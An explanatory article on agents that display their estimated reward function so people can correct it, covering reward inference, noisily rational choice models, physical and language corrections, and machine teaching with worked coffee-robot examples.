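# Agents that explain their current objective so humans can correct it

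## What the agent shows and what the human corrects

A learning agent that works for a person has to estimate what the person wants. Many agents act on that estimate without showing it. Others show it to the person, as a motion, a sentence or a set of numbers, and revise it when the person objects. Researchers have built such agents, including robot arms that change course after a push and language-model assistants that keep an editable summary of a user's preferences. Showing the estimate helps the person see what the agent has got wrong and correct only that.

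### Reward functions, features and weights

Most of this research borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A *reward function* is a rule that ranks outcomes or courses of action by giving each a number, with higher numbers being better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving style that crashes on one trip in ten and completes the rest safely earns 4 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50), so this reward function ranks it above staying parked. Few passengers would agree with that ranking, although each number looks sensible by itself.

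Designers usually build the reward from *features*, which are measurable aspects of behaviour. Each feature has a *weight*, which fixes how much it counts. In a linear reward function the agent multiplies each feature φ by its weight w and adds up the results:

R(route) = w₁φ₁(route) + w₂φ₂(route) + …

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses four features for a robot arm that carries a coffee cup across a cluttered table: distance from a laptop, height above the table, distance from a person, and how upright the cup is. The agent computes its *policy*, the rule that picks an action in each situation, from the reward function. A reward function carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. If someone moves the laptop, the arm should still keep clear of it but needs new motions to do so.

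In a smaller version of the coffee task, a robot has to carry coffee past a laptop. It scores each route from 0 to 1 on clearance (distance from the laptop) and on speed. The short route scores 0.1 on clearance and 0.9 on speed, and the wide route scores 0.9 on clearance and 0.3 on speed. The robot does not know how much weight the person gives clearance and speed, but it has three candidate sets of weights. Its *belief* is the set of probabilities it gives to these candidates, which start at one third each.

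| Candidate weighting (clearance, speed) | Reward of short route | Reward of wide route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-first (0.2, 0.8) | 0.74 | 0.42 | Short |
| Balanced (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.60 | Wide |
| Clearance-first (0.8, 0.2) | 0.26 | 0.78 | Wide |

The wide route averages 0.60 over the candidates and the short route 0.50, so a robot with no further evidence takes the wide route. If the two weights add up to 1, the short route scores higher once the clearance weight falls below 3/7, or about 0.43.

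### Why people do not just write the weights down

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) notes that people may find it hard to specify exactly how the things they want when driving should trade off against each other. Experts have the same difficulty. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 experts a toy problem in which an agent on a small grid has to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. More than half (53%) wrote reward functions whose best policy differed from what they intended. Part of the reason, according to Booth and colleagues, is that the experts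 judged how good each situation was on its own, whereas the algorithm adds up reward over the whole run. If the reward for not being thirsty is high enough, the best policy is to stay by the water and keep drinking.

Tuning is also slow. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land on a pad between two flags. Five of them saw only the total reward that their weights gave to sample landings. The other six also saw a running score of how well their weights matched an expert's preferences. Participants adjusted the weights 50 times on average without the score and 44 times with it. Agents trained on the final weights reached the pad in 20% of attempts without the score and 63% with it, though the groups were small and the standard errors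 were large (20 and 18 percentage points).

In *reward inference*, the agent instead estimates the reward function from what the person does, chooses, says or corrects, so the person doesn't have to calculate the weights. When the evidence is behaviour, researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the central difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal. For example, someone who carries the coffee along the wide route gives evidence against the speed-first weighting, but the demonstration fits every clearance weight above 3/7.

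Real demonstrations add another ambiguity. Merker and colleagues describe a person who concentrates on keeping the cup upright and so passes the laptop at varying distances. The variation could mean that the person doesn't care about the laptop, but it could equally mean that controlling everything at once was too hard. More demonstrations of the same sort will not show which explanation is right, so the agent has to ask or show its estimate.

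### The loop

An agent that does so works through five steps, and then repeats them.

1. **Infer.** The agent turns the evidence so far into a belief about the person's reward function.
2. **Show.** It presents its estimate. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish implicit communication, where the person watches what the robot does as it learns, from explicit communication, where the robot produces a signal designed for the purpose, such as highlighted regions on a screen.
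3. **Read.** The person works out from this what the agent's objective is.
4. **Correct.** The person compares that with what they want and responds. A *correction* is any input meant to change the agent's estimate: a push on the arm, a rejected proposal, a new demonstration, an edited weight or sentence.
5. **Update.** The agent treats the correction as new evidence and revises its belief.

The agent cannot observe how a person reads what it shows, and the person can misread it even when all the agent's calculations are right. It helps to distinguish the person's *true objective*, the *agent's estimate* of it, and the *person's reading*, which is the person's estimate of the agent's estimate. In *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) build their system around these quantities and define alignment as closing two gaps, one between the agent's estimate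 and the true objective and one between the person's reading and the agent's estimate.

The coffee robot can behave correctly while its estimate of the person's weighting is wrong. Suppose the person's true weighting is clearance-first and the robot's estimate is balanced. The robot takes the wide route. The person sees the cup pass well clear of the laptop, concludes that the robot has understood, and stops correcting it. The next day a chair obstructs the wide route, and the route's speed score drops from 0.3 to 0. On the balanced weighting the wide route is now worth 0.45 and the short one 0.50, so the robot carries the coffee close to the laptop. By the person's own weights, that choice scores 0.26, while the wide route would have scored 0.72 even with the chair in the way. A person who wrongly thinks that the robot still puts speed first can also waste effort correcting an estimate that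 is already good, and may push it too far.

Ordinary reward inference tries only to close the gap between the agent's estimate and the true objective. The algorithm searches for weights that explain the person's demonstrations or answers. It doesn't model what the person believes about the agent, so those beliefs can become less accurate without affecting the fit. Gombolay, in *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* (2024), describes modern robot learning as typically one-way and closed to inspection, and cites work in which people became worse teachers when they had only the robot's attempts to go by. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, add that to teach well, a person must keep track of the agent's beliefs throughout, which may exceed human memory and attention. According to Yuan and colleagues,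 much work on explainable AI has the reverse shortcoming, because the person learns about the machine but the person's replies rarely change how it decides.

Merker and colleagues tested ways of prompting a teacher with 12 people and a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, participants received no guidance, watched the robot carry out its current policy, or read a sentence naming the feature the robot was uncertain about. Demonstrations given after reading the sentence improved the learned reward function by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Those given after watching the robot made it worse by 0.016, which was not statistically different from the loss of 0.018 with no guidance. These changes are small, and the experimenters made sure that the sentence always named the right feature. The learning rule also gave that feature extra weight, which only the sentence could justify. The result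 is still evidence against the assumption that people can tell what a robot has failed to learn by watching it.

### Explaining an objective and explaining an action

Many systems explain one decision at a time. The coffee robot might report that it went wide to stay clear of the laptop. That would be true under either the balanced or the clearance-first weighting, so the person can't tell which one the robot is using. A report that clearance and speed count equally would let the person foresee the trouble with the chair and correct the weights beforehand. An explanation of the objective has to let people predict what the agent will do in situations that have not yet come up.

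It also requires more of the person. Sanneman and Shah point out that someone can understand every weight and still be unable to work out the plan that follows from them. Some mistakes also have nothing to do with the objective. If the robot went close to the laptop because its camera missed it, the weights may be right, and raising the clearance weight would then make them wrong. In this case, an explanation of the single action is more useful because it can expose the fault in perception.

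### Origins

Wiener raised the concern decades before the methods existed. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) warned that people who cannot interfere with a fast machine once it is running must be certain that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire", not a "colorful imitation of it". Wiener also argued that the power to change a machine's course is not enough if people lack the information to use it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because signals about the body's position are missing. In 2000, Ng and Russell published algorithms for recovering a reward function from behaviour, and four years later Abbeel and Ng used them to learn tasks from an expert's demonstrations. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) recast the problem as a game in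 which a person and a robot share a reward function that the robot does not at first know. Two-way protocols, such as the one that Yuan and colleagues tested in a scouting game in 2022, also have the machine deliberately send information back to the person.

### Measures of success

*Weight error* is the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones, often the sum of the absolute differences. *Regret* is how much reward, by the person's true objective, the agent loses by following its estimate. How well a learner appears to do can depend on the measure. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated people who settled hard comparisons in ways that the learner did not assume, and found large losses in accuracy on some measures and modest losses on others. In the coffee example, the same weight error can come with different regrets.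 If the true weighting is balanced and the robot's estimate is clearance-first, the weight error is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the regret is zero, since both weightings favour the wide route. If the estimate is speed-first instead, the weight error is again 0.6 but the regret is 0.10. If the true weighting is speed-first and the estimate is balanced, the weight error is still 0.6 and the regret is 0.32.

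*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) reports a similarly loose link in robot path planning. In one comparison, the error in the robot's path during training had a correlation of 0.80 with its path error in new scenarios, while weight error had a correlation of only 0.27. In another, neither measure predicted path error in new scenarios. As with the chair, low regret in a single scene does not guarantee low regret in others, so a fair test needs scenes that are new to the agent.

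*Rank agreement* asks only whether two orderings match. The usual statistic is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (reversed) through about 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). It compares items pair by pair. With four goals there are six pairs, and an estimate that gets five in the right order and one in the wrong order scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A variant called tau-b allows for ties:

τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

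P and Q count the pairs on which the orderings agree and disagree, and X₀ and Y₀ count the pairs tied in only one of them. Yuan and colleagues apply Kendall's tau to the importance of goals. Both papers by Muslimani and colleagues apply tau-b to whole courses of behaviour, so nobody needs to know the true weights and a set of human preferences is enough. But tau ignores how large the differences are, so the balanced and clearance-first weightings score a perfect 1 because they rank the two coffee routes identically.

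These measures can also test how well the person understands the agent's objective, with the agent's estimate as the correct answer. Sanneman and Shah propose asking people to describe the robot's objective, pick out its features, choose the behaviour it would rate highest, or demonstrate that behaviour themselves. They score the demonstration as one minus the ratio of regret to the best achievable reward. This score can be lenient. If the coffee robot's estimate is balanced and the person wrongly demonstrates the short route, the score is still 1 − 0.10/0.60, or 0.83.

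Evaluations also need to measure the person's effort. Researchers count corrections, record the time spent, or use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on how demanding and frustrating a task felt. These measures can diverge. In the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, the running score cut reported workload by about 30% but the number of adjustments by only 12%.

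## How a correction changes the agent's estimate

People sometimes choose the worse of two options because they are careless or misjudge the difference. An agent that assumed every choice was correct could rule out the true objective after one mistake. Researchers therefore commonly use the *noisily rational model*, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people are more likely to choose better options.

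### The noisily rational model

Suppose a person with reward function R chooses an option c from a set of options C. The model gives that choice the probability

P(c | R) = exp(β × R(c)) / Σ exp(β × R(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the agent assumes the person picks the better option. If β is 0, every option is equally likely and the agent learns nothing from the choice. As β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. With two options, the formula depends only on β and the difference between their rewards.

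Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the exponential form with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Many patterns of choice would fall short of the best possible reward by a given amount on average. The exponential form is the one that adds no further assumptions (technically, it has maximum entropy). The larger the shortfall, the smaller β is.

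The agent then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each candidate reward function by the probability that someone with that reward function would have made the observed choice, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(R | c) = P(c | R) × P(R) / Σ P(c | R′) × P(R′), where the sum runs over every candidate R′.

In the coffee example, the robot starts with a probability of one third for each of its three candidate weightings. It shows the person both routes, and the person prefers the wide one. With β = 5, the update is as follows.

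| Candidate weighting | Wide route's reward minus short route's | Probability of preferring the wide route | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-first | −0.32 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Balanced | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Clearance-first | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.54 |

The mean clearance weight rises from 0.50 to 0.63, which is enough to prevent the mistake with the chair. When the chair cuts the wide route's speed score to 0, that route is still worth 0.57 on the new mean weights and the short route only 0.40, so the robot keeps clear of the laptop.

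If the robot had assumed a person who never errs, it would have ruled out the speed-first weighting and left the other two equally likely, because both favour the wide route. With β = 5, it also shifts probability towards clearance-first, because someone with balanced weights gains little from the wide route and would quite often choose the short one. An agent with the wrong value of β learns too much or too little from each answer.

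Inconsistent answers are also informative. If the person sees the same routes again and now prefers the short one, the balanced weighting becomes the most probable, at 0.54, because someone with those weights has little reason to prefer either route.

### Pushes on a robot arm

Robots have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. Under *impedance control*, an arm gives way like a spring, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. If the plan was wrong, the person has to keep pushing until the task ends. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong. The robot computed its path from its weights, so a push is evidence that the weights are wrong. The robot should therefore change them and plan again.

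A push happens at one moment, whereas the reward depends on the whole path. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore convert the push into a complete path that the person might have wanted. They bend the planned path where the person pushed and spread the bend smoothly along the rest of it. They then assume that the person is noisily rational about such paths, with a penalty for effort because people prefer not to push far. The denominator of the formula would cover every possible path, which is too much to compute while the arm is moving, so they approximate it around the planned path. If the robot's initial uncertainty about the weights follows a bell curve, the most probable weights after a push are

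w_new = w_old + α × (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path))

Here Φ is the total of each feature along a path. The step size α reflects how unsure the robot was at the start. Unlike the three-candidate robot, this one keeps a single best estimate of the weights and no probabilities for the alternatives.

Suppose the coffee robot starts with the speed-first weights (0.2 for clearance, 0.8 for speed) and sets off on the short route. The person pushes the arm outwards, onto a path that scores 0.5 on clearance and 0.6 on speed. Compared with the plan, clearance is up by 0.4 and speed is down by 0.3. With α = 0.5, the weights become 0.4 and 0.65. The short route still wins, by 0.625 to 0.555. A second push of the same size brings the weights to 0.6 and 0.5, and now the wide route wins by 0.69 to 0.51. (The weights no longer add up to 1, but only their ratio affects which route is better.)

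The speed weight has also fallen, although the person may have had no opinion about speed. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues limit this unintended learning by updating only the feature that the person most likely meant to correct. Because the robot has changed its weights and not just its path, a push towards one table also brings the robot closer to the next.

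Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with 10 people, all with technical backgrounds, and a seven-joint arm that carried a cup. In three tasks, the robot began with a wrong objective that made it tilt the cup, carry it too high above the table, or pass over a laptop. Each participant attempted every task twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot that used impedance control alone. The experimenters chose the true objective and showed participants the desired motion because they could not observe participants' private preferences.

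With the learning robot, participants applied less force (F(1, 116) = 86.29) and spent less time pushing (F(1, 116) = 75.52), and the robot's path was closer to the desired one (F(1, 116) = 21.85; p < 0.0001 for all three). On seven-point scales, participants rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and 4.8 for collaboration, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for the other robot.

However, people did not find the learning robot any easier to anticipate (4.7 against 4.9, p = 0.82), even though their pushes had improved its estimate of the objective. One participant remarked that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "fall into another mode". The test was also easy for the learning rule, because the robot knew in advance which two features mattered, velocity and one specific to the task.

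### What each kind of input carries

Jeon and colleagues treat comparisons, pushes and many other inputs as the same kind of evidence, a choice from a set of options. To use the noisily rational formula, an agent needs to know the person's options and have a *grounding*, which translates each option into robot behaviour that a reward function can score. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running. The robot can compare stopping where it was with carrying on, and conclude that carrying on would have been worse.

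| Input | What the person could have chosen | Behaviour that the agent scores |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of the two routes shown | The chosen route |
| Acceptance or rejection | Accept or reject | The robot's route if accepted, the route the person expected if rejected |
| Demonstration | Any route the person could have shown | The demonstrated route |
| Push | Any displacement of the arm | The planned route, bent to fit the push |
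| Edited weight | Any weights the person could have entered | What the robot does with those weights in situations the person had in mind |

The entry for edited weights adapts what Jeon and colleagues propose for reward functions that a designer writes by hand.

The set of options affects how much the agent learns from the same behaviour. Suppose the coffee robot also has a middle route, which scores 0.6 on clearance and 0.7 on speed. Under balanced weights, the middle route now scores 0.65 overall, above the wide route's 0.60. If the person demonstrates the wide route when all three are available, the probability of clearance-first rises to 0.59, compared with 0.54 after the two-way comparison, because someone with balanced weights would more often have taken the middle route. But nobody mentioned the middle route, and the agent's inference is unsound if the person did not know about it.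 Jeon and colleagues point out the same risk, since the agent never observes an implicit set of options and may get it wrong.

A small grid example, in which a robot has to reach a goal near a rug, shows how comparisons, demonstrations and pushes differ as evidence. The robot doesn't know how much weight to give to avoiding the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. When a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the answer rules out only the weights that favour walking on the rug. A demonstration also rules out weights that favour dirtying the rug or missing the goal, since the person could have done either. A push is nearly as informative as a demonstration, but gives no evidence about the goal because every corrected path still ends there.

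In simulations with 50 different true reward functions, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed the candidate reward functions quickly at first, but then progress levelled off. Comparisons were slower but eventually more precise. This difference is useful for an agent that can choose what to ask.

Acceptance and rejection are harder to interpret, because people judge a robot against what they expected of it. If someone expected the wide route and rejects the short one, the agent can update as if they had compared the two and chosen the wide one. If the agent doesn't know what the person expected, it learns only that they had something better in mind. Acceptance can be even weaker evidence, since a person who expected a spill may be content with a mediocre route.

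When a person edits a weight directly, the agent could simply adopt the new number, but Jeon and colleagues would have it treat hand-written rewards as evidence about the true objective, reliable only for the situations the writer considered. A person who sees the robot take the short route and raises the clearance weight from 0.2 to 0.8 may only want the wide route, which any weight above 3/7 would produce. Some caution is reasonable, since even the experts tested by Booth and colleagues often got their reward functions wrong. But an agent that second-guesses edits may fail to do what a person deliberately typed.

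All these inputs are evidence about the same candidate reward functions, so an agent can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each type of input. This assumes that the inputs are independent given the reward function.

### Timing and everyday adjustments

People also choose when to intervene, and until recently most methods ignored that timing. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a model to predict when people would correct a robot's motion, given a possible goal. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the time of a correction. Timing helped the robot guess the goal from the first movement of a correction, but it added little when the robot needed to constrain the goal's location precisely.

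Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from a dataset of 120 people supervising a robot arm. They assumed that each corrected motion was better than the one it replaced, but not necessarily the best possible. Comparing the two motions moment by moment gave a much better estimate of the goal than comparing them as wholes, with an average mismatch (KL divergence) from the true goal of 0.07 rather than 0.70. They also assumed that, in the person's view, the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse until the person intervened. A model trained on that assumption predicted the time of the next correction to within about a second on average. They have not yet used the learned values to control a robot, so we don't know whether people would have to correct it less often.

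People also leave evidence without intending to correct anything. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up by a front door. Somebody must have put them there, so a robot can infer that the arrangement matters. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025), by Li, Jiao and colleagues, applies a similar idea to housework. When a person gives instructions or rearranges objects, perhaps without thinking about it, a language model summarises the preference in words and uses it in later plans. The model learns from examples in its prompt, without retraining.

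In table-tidying tests with everyday objects, the learned sentences had a similarity of 0.86 to the true preference, compared with 0.39 when the researchers removed the preference-learning part of the prompt. Scores for applying the preference in new scenes differed much less, at 93 out of 100 with that part and 89 without it. The researchers observed that language models already share many common household preferences, which may partly explain the small difference. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than the models of 2026.

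### Resolving ambiguous corrections

When a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table edge, follows a longer path and changes posture. Any of these changes could be what the person wanted. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let the person move the laptop instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges a virtual scene until the motion is acceptable, so only the moved object can explain the correction. In their test scene, a harmless cup stood next to the laptop, and none of the models trained on arm corrections identified the laptop as the object to avoid. With scene edits, one model learned roughly the right region, while two others marked too wide an area. The researchers produced all the corrections themselves and have not yet studied whether ordinary users would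 correct a scene this way.

Words can resolve the same ambiguity. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends the update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues to a push accompanied by a spoken remark. A language model identifies the features the remark concerns, suggests how far their weights should move, and rates how specific the remark was. The robot then holds the other weights nearly fixed. If the person pushes the coffee robot and says "keep away from the laptop", the clearance weight rises and the speed weight hardly changes. If the remark is vague, the robot relies more on the push. In simulated driving and manipulation, QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with pushes alone and with simpler ways of combining pushes and remarks. Participants in user studies also found the system more understandable. *Masked IRL* (2025) similarly combines instructions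 with demonstrations to teach the robot which parts of a scene should not affect the reward.

People can also teach an agent by describing how a motion should improve, instead of picking the better of two motions. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) reports that people's ratings were 23.9% higher when they gave descriptions, and teaching was 11.3% more time-efficient.

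The updates described so far change the weights of the robot's existing features or teach it one new feature from examples. A remark can also show that the list of features is wrong. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model responds to "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" by adding distance from the laptop as a feature, broadening it to all electronics, and removing an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. The system, called FLEX, scored 0.99 on simulated navigation tasks that needed all three kinds of edit, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored 0.69, and one that could only remove them scored 0.83.

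Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm and rated FLEX higher than both of those methods for understanding their intent. The experimenters had assigned the participants' preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX depends on the language model's common sense and, according to its developers, fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. It also learns nothing about weights from a remark. If someone says "stay even further away from the laptop" and distance from the laptop is already on its list, FLEX ignores "even further".

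## Showing the objective through chosen behaviour

A person must work out an agent's objective before they can correct it. The agent can help by demonstrating the objective. This reverses the usual roles, because the agent teaches and the person infers a reward function from its behaviour. How much the person learns depends on which behaviour the agent shows.

### Why ordinary behaviour reveals little

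On an empty highway, an aggressive self-driving car and a defensive one both stay in their lane at the speed limit, because no other car forces a trade-off between safety and speed. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) point out that a passenger who has mostly seen a car drive like this will struggle to predict what it does in heavier traffic. Merging next to another car is more informative, because the self-driving car has to either speed up and cut in or brake and fall in behind.

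The coffee robot has the same problem. Suppose it has settled on balanced weights and carries the cup in four different scenes. If the person knows that the two weights add up to 1, they learn something different about the clearance weight from each run.

| Scene | Route the robot takes | What this implies about the clearance weight |
|---|---|---|
| No laptop on the table | Short | Nothing |
| Wide route faster than usual (speed score 0.6) | Wide | Above 0.27 |
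| Usual scene (speed score 0.3) | Wide | Above 0.43 |
| Chair in the way (speed score 0) | Short | Below 0.53 |

Someone could watch the first two scenes for weeks and learn only that the weight is above 0.27, but watching one run in each of the other two scenes shows that it is between 0.43 and 0.53. In *machine teaching*, the teacher uses a model of how the learner learns to search for the examples that will teach that learner best.

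### The smallest sufficient set of demonstrations

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) formalises this search for a learner that reasons perfectly. The teacher cannot pin down the exact reward weights, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In the paper's formulation, the teacher only has to bring the learner to some reward function in the policy's *behavioural equivalence class*, the set of all reward functions under which that policy is optimal.

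Every action in a demonstration rules out some weights. If the agent takes action a in situation s when it could have taken b, a learner who trusts the demonstration can conclude that

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

The vector w lists the weights, and μ(s, a) lists the total amount of each feature that the agent expects to collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Each such inequality splits the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. The thresholds in the table for the coffee example are boundaries of this kind.

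Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), looks for the fewest demonstrations that make all the necessary cuts.

1. Compute the agent's optimal policy and the feature totals that follow from each action.
2. List every inequality that the whole policy implies.
3. Delete the redundant ones, using linear programming.
4. Generate candidate demonstrations from each starting position, and note which of the remaining inequalities each one establishes.
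5. Choose the demonstration that establishes the most inequalities, then the one that adds the most of those still missing, and continue until none are left.

In the coffee example, step 3 deletes "above 0.27" because "above 0.43" already implies it. Step 5 then picks the usual scene and the scene with the chair. These two are enough, because any clearance weight between 0.43 and 0.53 produces the same behaviour in all four scenes. But the guarantee covers only those four scenes. In a new scene where the route changes at a weight of 0.48, two people who had both learned the lesson perfectly could predict different routes.

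Brown and Niekum use a grid of two rows and three columns to show why the starting position matters. The goal is the top-left cell, the top-middle cell is grey, and the rest are white. An agent that starts in the top-right corner and goes round by the bottom row crosses three white cells to avoid one grey one. Without discounting, this would show that the penalty for a grey cell is at least three times the penalty for a white one. The example discounts rewards by 10% per step, which lowers the figure to 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³, or 2.539. The whole policy can be learned from that single run. If the agent starts in the bottom-right corner instead, the path along the bottom is no longer than the path through the grey cell, so the run shows only that the penalty for grey is at least as large as the penalty for white.

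An earlier method, by Cakmak and Lopes, chose demonstrations that shrank the volume of the remaining weights. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions, the remaining weights lie on a flat surface with no volume, so the method measures no remaining uncertainty and can stop too soon. Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random grids with eight features. Even with ten million samples to estimate the volume, the older method showed 8.5 actions on average, took nearly three hours, and left the learner choosing wrongly in 19% of states. SCOT showed 17.2 actions, took about a second, and left errors in 0.7% of states. The learners were algorithms that treated every demonstration as correct and made every valid inference from it.

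### Modelling how people infer an objective

In the driving simulation that Huang and colleagues built, a perfect reasoner could infer the car's objective from one example, because each candidate set of weights led to an at least slightly different path. A human passenger would not notice most of those differences.

Huang and colleagues therefore model a person who starts with a belief about the car's weights and updates it by Bayes' rule after each example. The update depends on how probable the person would find the path shown if the car had weights w. For an exact learner, this probability is 1 if the path is the best possible under w, and 0 otherwise. In the approximate models, it depends on how close the path is to the best path under w. They tried three measures of closeness: the difference in reward, the average physical distance between the two paths, and whether both paths follow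 the same broad strategy, such as merging ahead of the other car. In some versions, the modelled person discards every candidate w whose best path is too far from the one shown. In others, the person gradually lowers the probability of such candidates. Gradual updating with the reward measure gives the same formula as the noisily rational model, but here the car drives perfectly and the error is in the person's judgement.

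The car uses its model of the person to choose which examples to show. For each possible traffic scene, it computes its own best path and the probability the modelled person would give to the true weights after seeing that path. It adds the scene that raises this probability most to the lesson, then repeats the process, up to ten examples.

The experiment used 21,216 highway scenes, each with three lanes and one other car. Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched the examples chosen under one model, then picked the car's path from four options in each of six new scenes. They also rated their confidence, which counted for them if right and against them if wrong.

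The best model measured physical distance and discarded candidates outright. People taught with it scored significantly higher than people taught by the exact model (p = 0.025). This comparison somewhat favours the best model, since the researchers picked it from five approximate models after seeing the scores. Most of the others did little better than the exact model. In a follow-up with 28 people who saw eight random scenes, the best model's advantage over random examples was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

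People also made a kind of mistake that none of the models had predicted. Those who had seen the car merge in front of others, but never behind, tended to assume that it always merged in front. On tests of merging behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. The total number of examples barely correlated with test scores (r = 0.03), but a count that penalised one-sided examples correlated strongly (r = 0.83). Huang and colleagues therefore added examples until the lesson covered every strategy. People taught this way did score higher than the random group, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, without correction for multiple comparisons). Random scenes that covered every strategy did not produce a significant gain. An agent trying to convey a trade-off should evidently show situations on both sides of it, as the coffee robot does by taking the wide route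 in one scene and the short route in another.

### Choosing examples that contradict expectations

A demonstration also teaches more when it differs from what the person expected. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) adapted demonstrations to human learners by favouring simple scenes and visible patterns, which improved people's performance. Their next method, in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also took account of what the learner already believed. They explain it with a delivery robot that is penalised three times as much for crossing mud as for taking one step.

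The robot first takes a two-step detour around some mud. The person learns that the penalty for mud is at least as high as the penalty for two steps, but it could be far higher. In the next scene, avoiding the mud would take four extra steps. A person who now thinks the mud penalty is very high expects another detour, but the robot drives straight through, because the penalty is 3 for the mud and 4 for the detour. From this, the person learns that the penalty for mud is no higher than the penalty for four steps.

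Standard reward inference would not capture why this second demonstration is useful, because it compares the robot's path with alternatives that change one action and then return to the robot's own policy. One alternative avoids the mud at first but goes through it later, which no consistent reward function in this task would lead to. The new method instead samples reward functions the person might currently believe and works out the path each one predicts. It then shows the demonstration that would rule out the largest share of those reward functions, updates its model of the person, and repeats.

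Lee and colleagues tested the method online with 216 people and three grid tasks. They told participants which features mattered but not their weights. They also disguised objects such as mud as coloured shapes so participants could not rely on common sense. After five to seven demonstrations per task, participants predicted the robot's path in six new scenes.

| Test difficulty | Correct with the new method | Correct with the older method |
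|---|---|---|
| Easy | 83% | 90% |
| Hard | 44% | 37% |

Both differences were statistically significant, but there was no significant effect overall. Participants also found the new demonstrations more mentally demanding. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. A method that always shows the most informative example works well only if people can absorb it.

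The study did produce a useful way to predict which tests people will get wrong. The researchers estimated how many of the reward functions a person still considers plausible would lead to the correct answer, and rated a test as hard when few of them would. Participants correctly answered 86% of the tests rated easy, 71% of those rated medium and 40% of those rated hard.

### Testing the learner between demonstrations

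These methods plan lessons by predicting what the person will learn, but do not check whether the person has learned it. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) added tests whose results determine what the robot shows next.

Their system represents the person's possible beliefs with a *particle filter*, a large collection of candidate weightings, each scored for plausibility. After a demonstration, candidates that fit it gain plausibility relative to the rest, and those that fit it worst lose the most. When the person gives a wrong test answer, the system compares their path with the correct one to infer which trade-off they misjudged, then adjusts the scores. If the answers conflict badly with its model of the person's beliefs, the system resets the collection. The 2022 method had no equivalent because it assumed that the person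 had learned everything it demonstrated.

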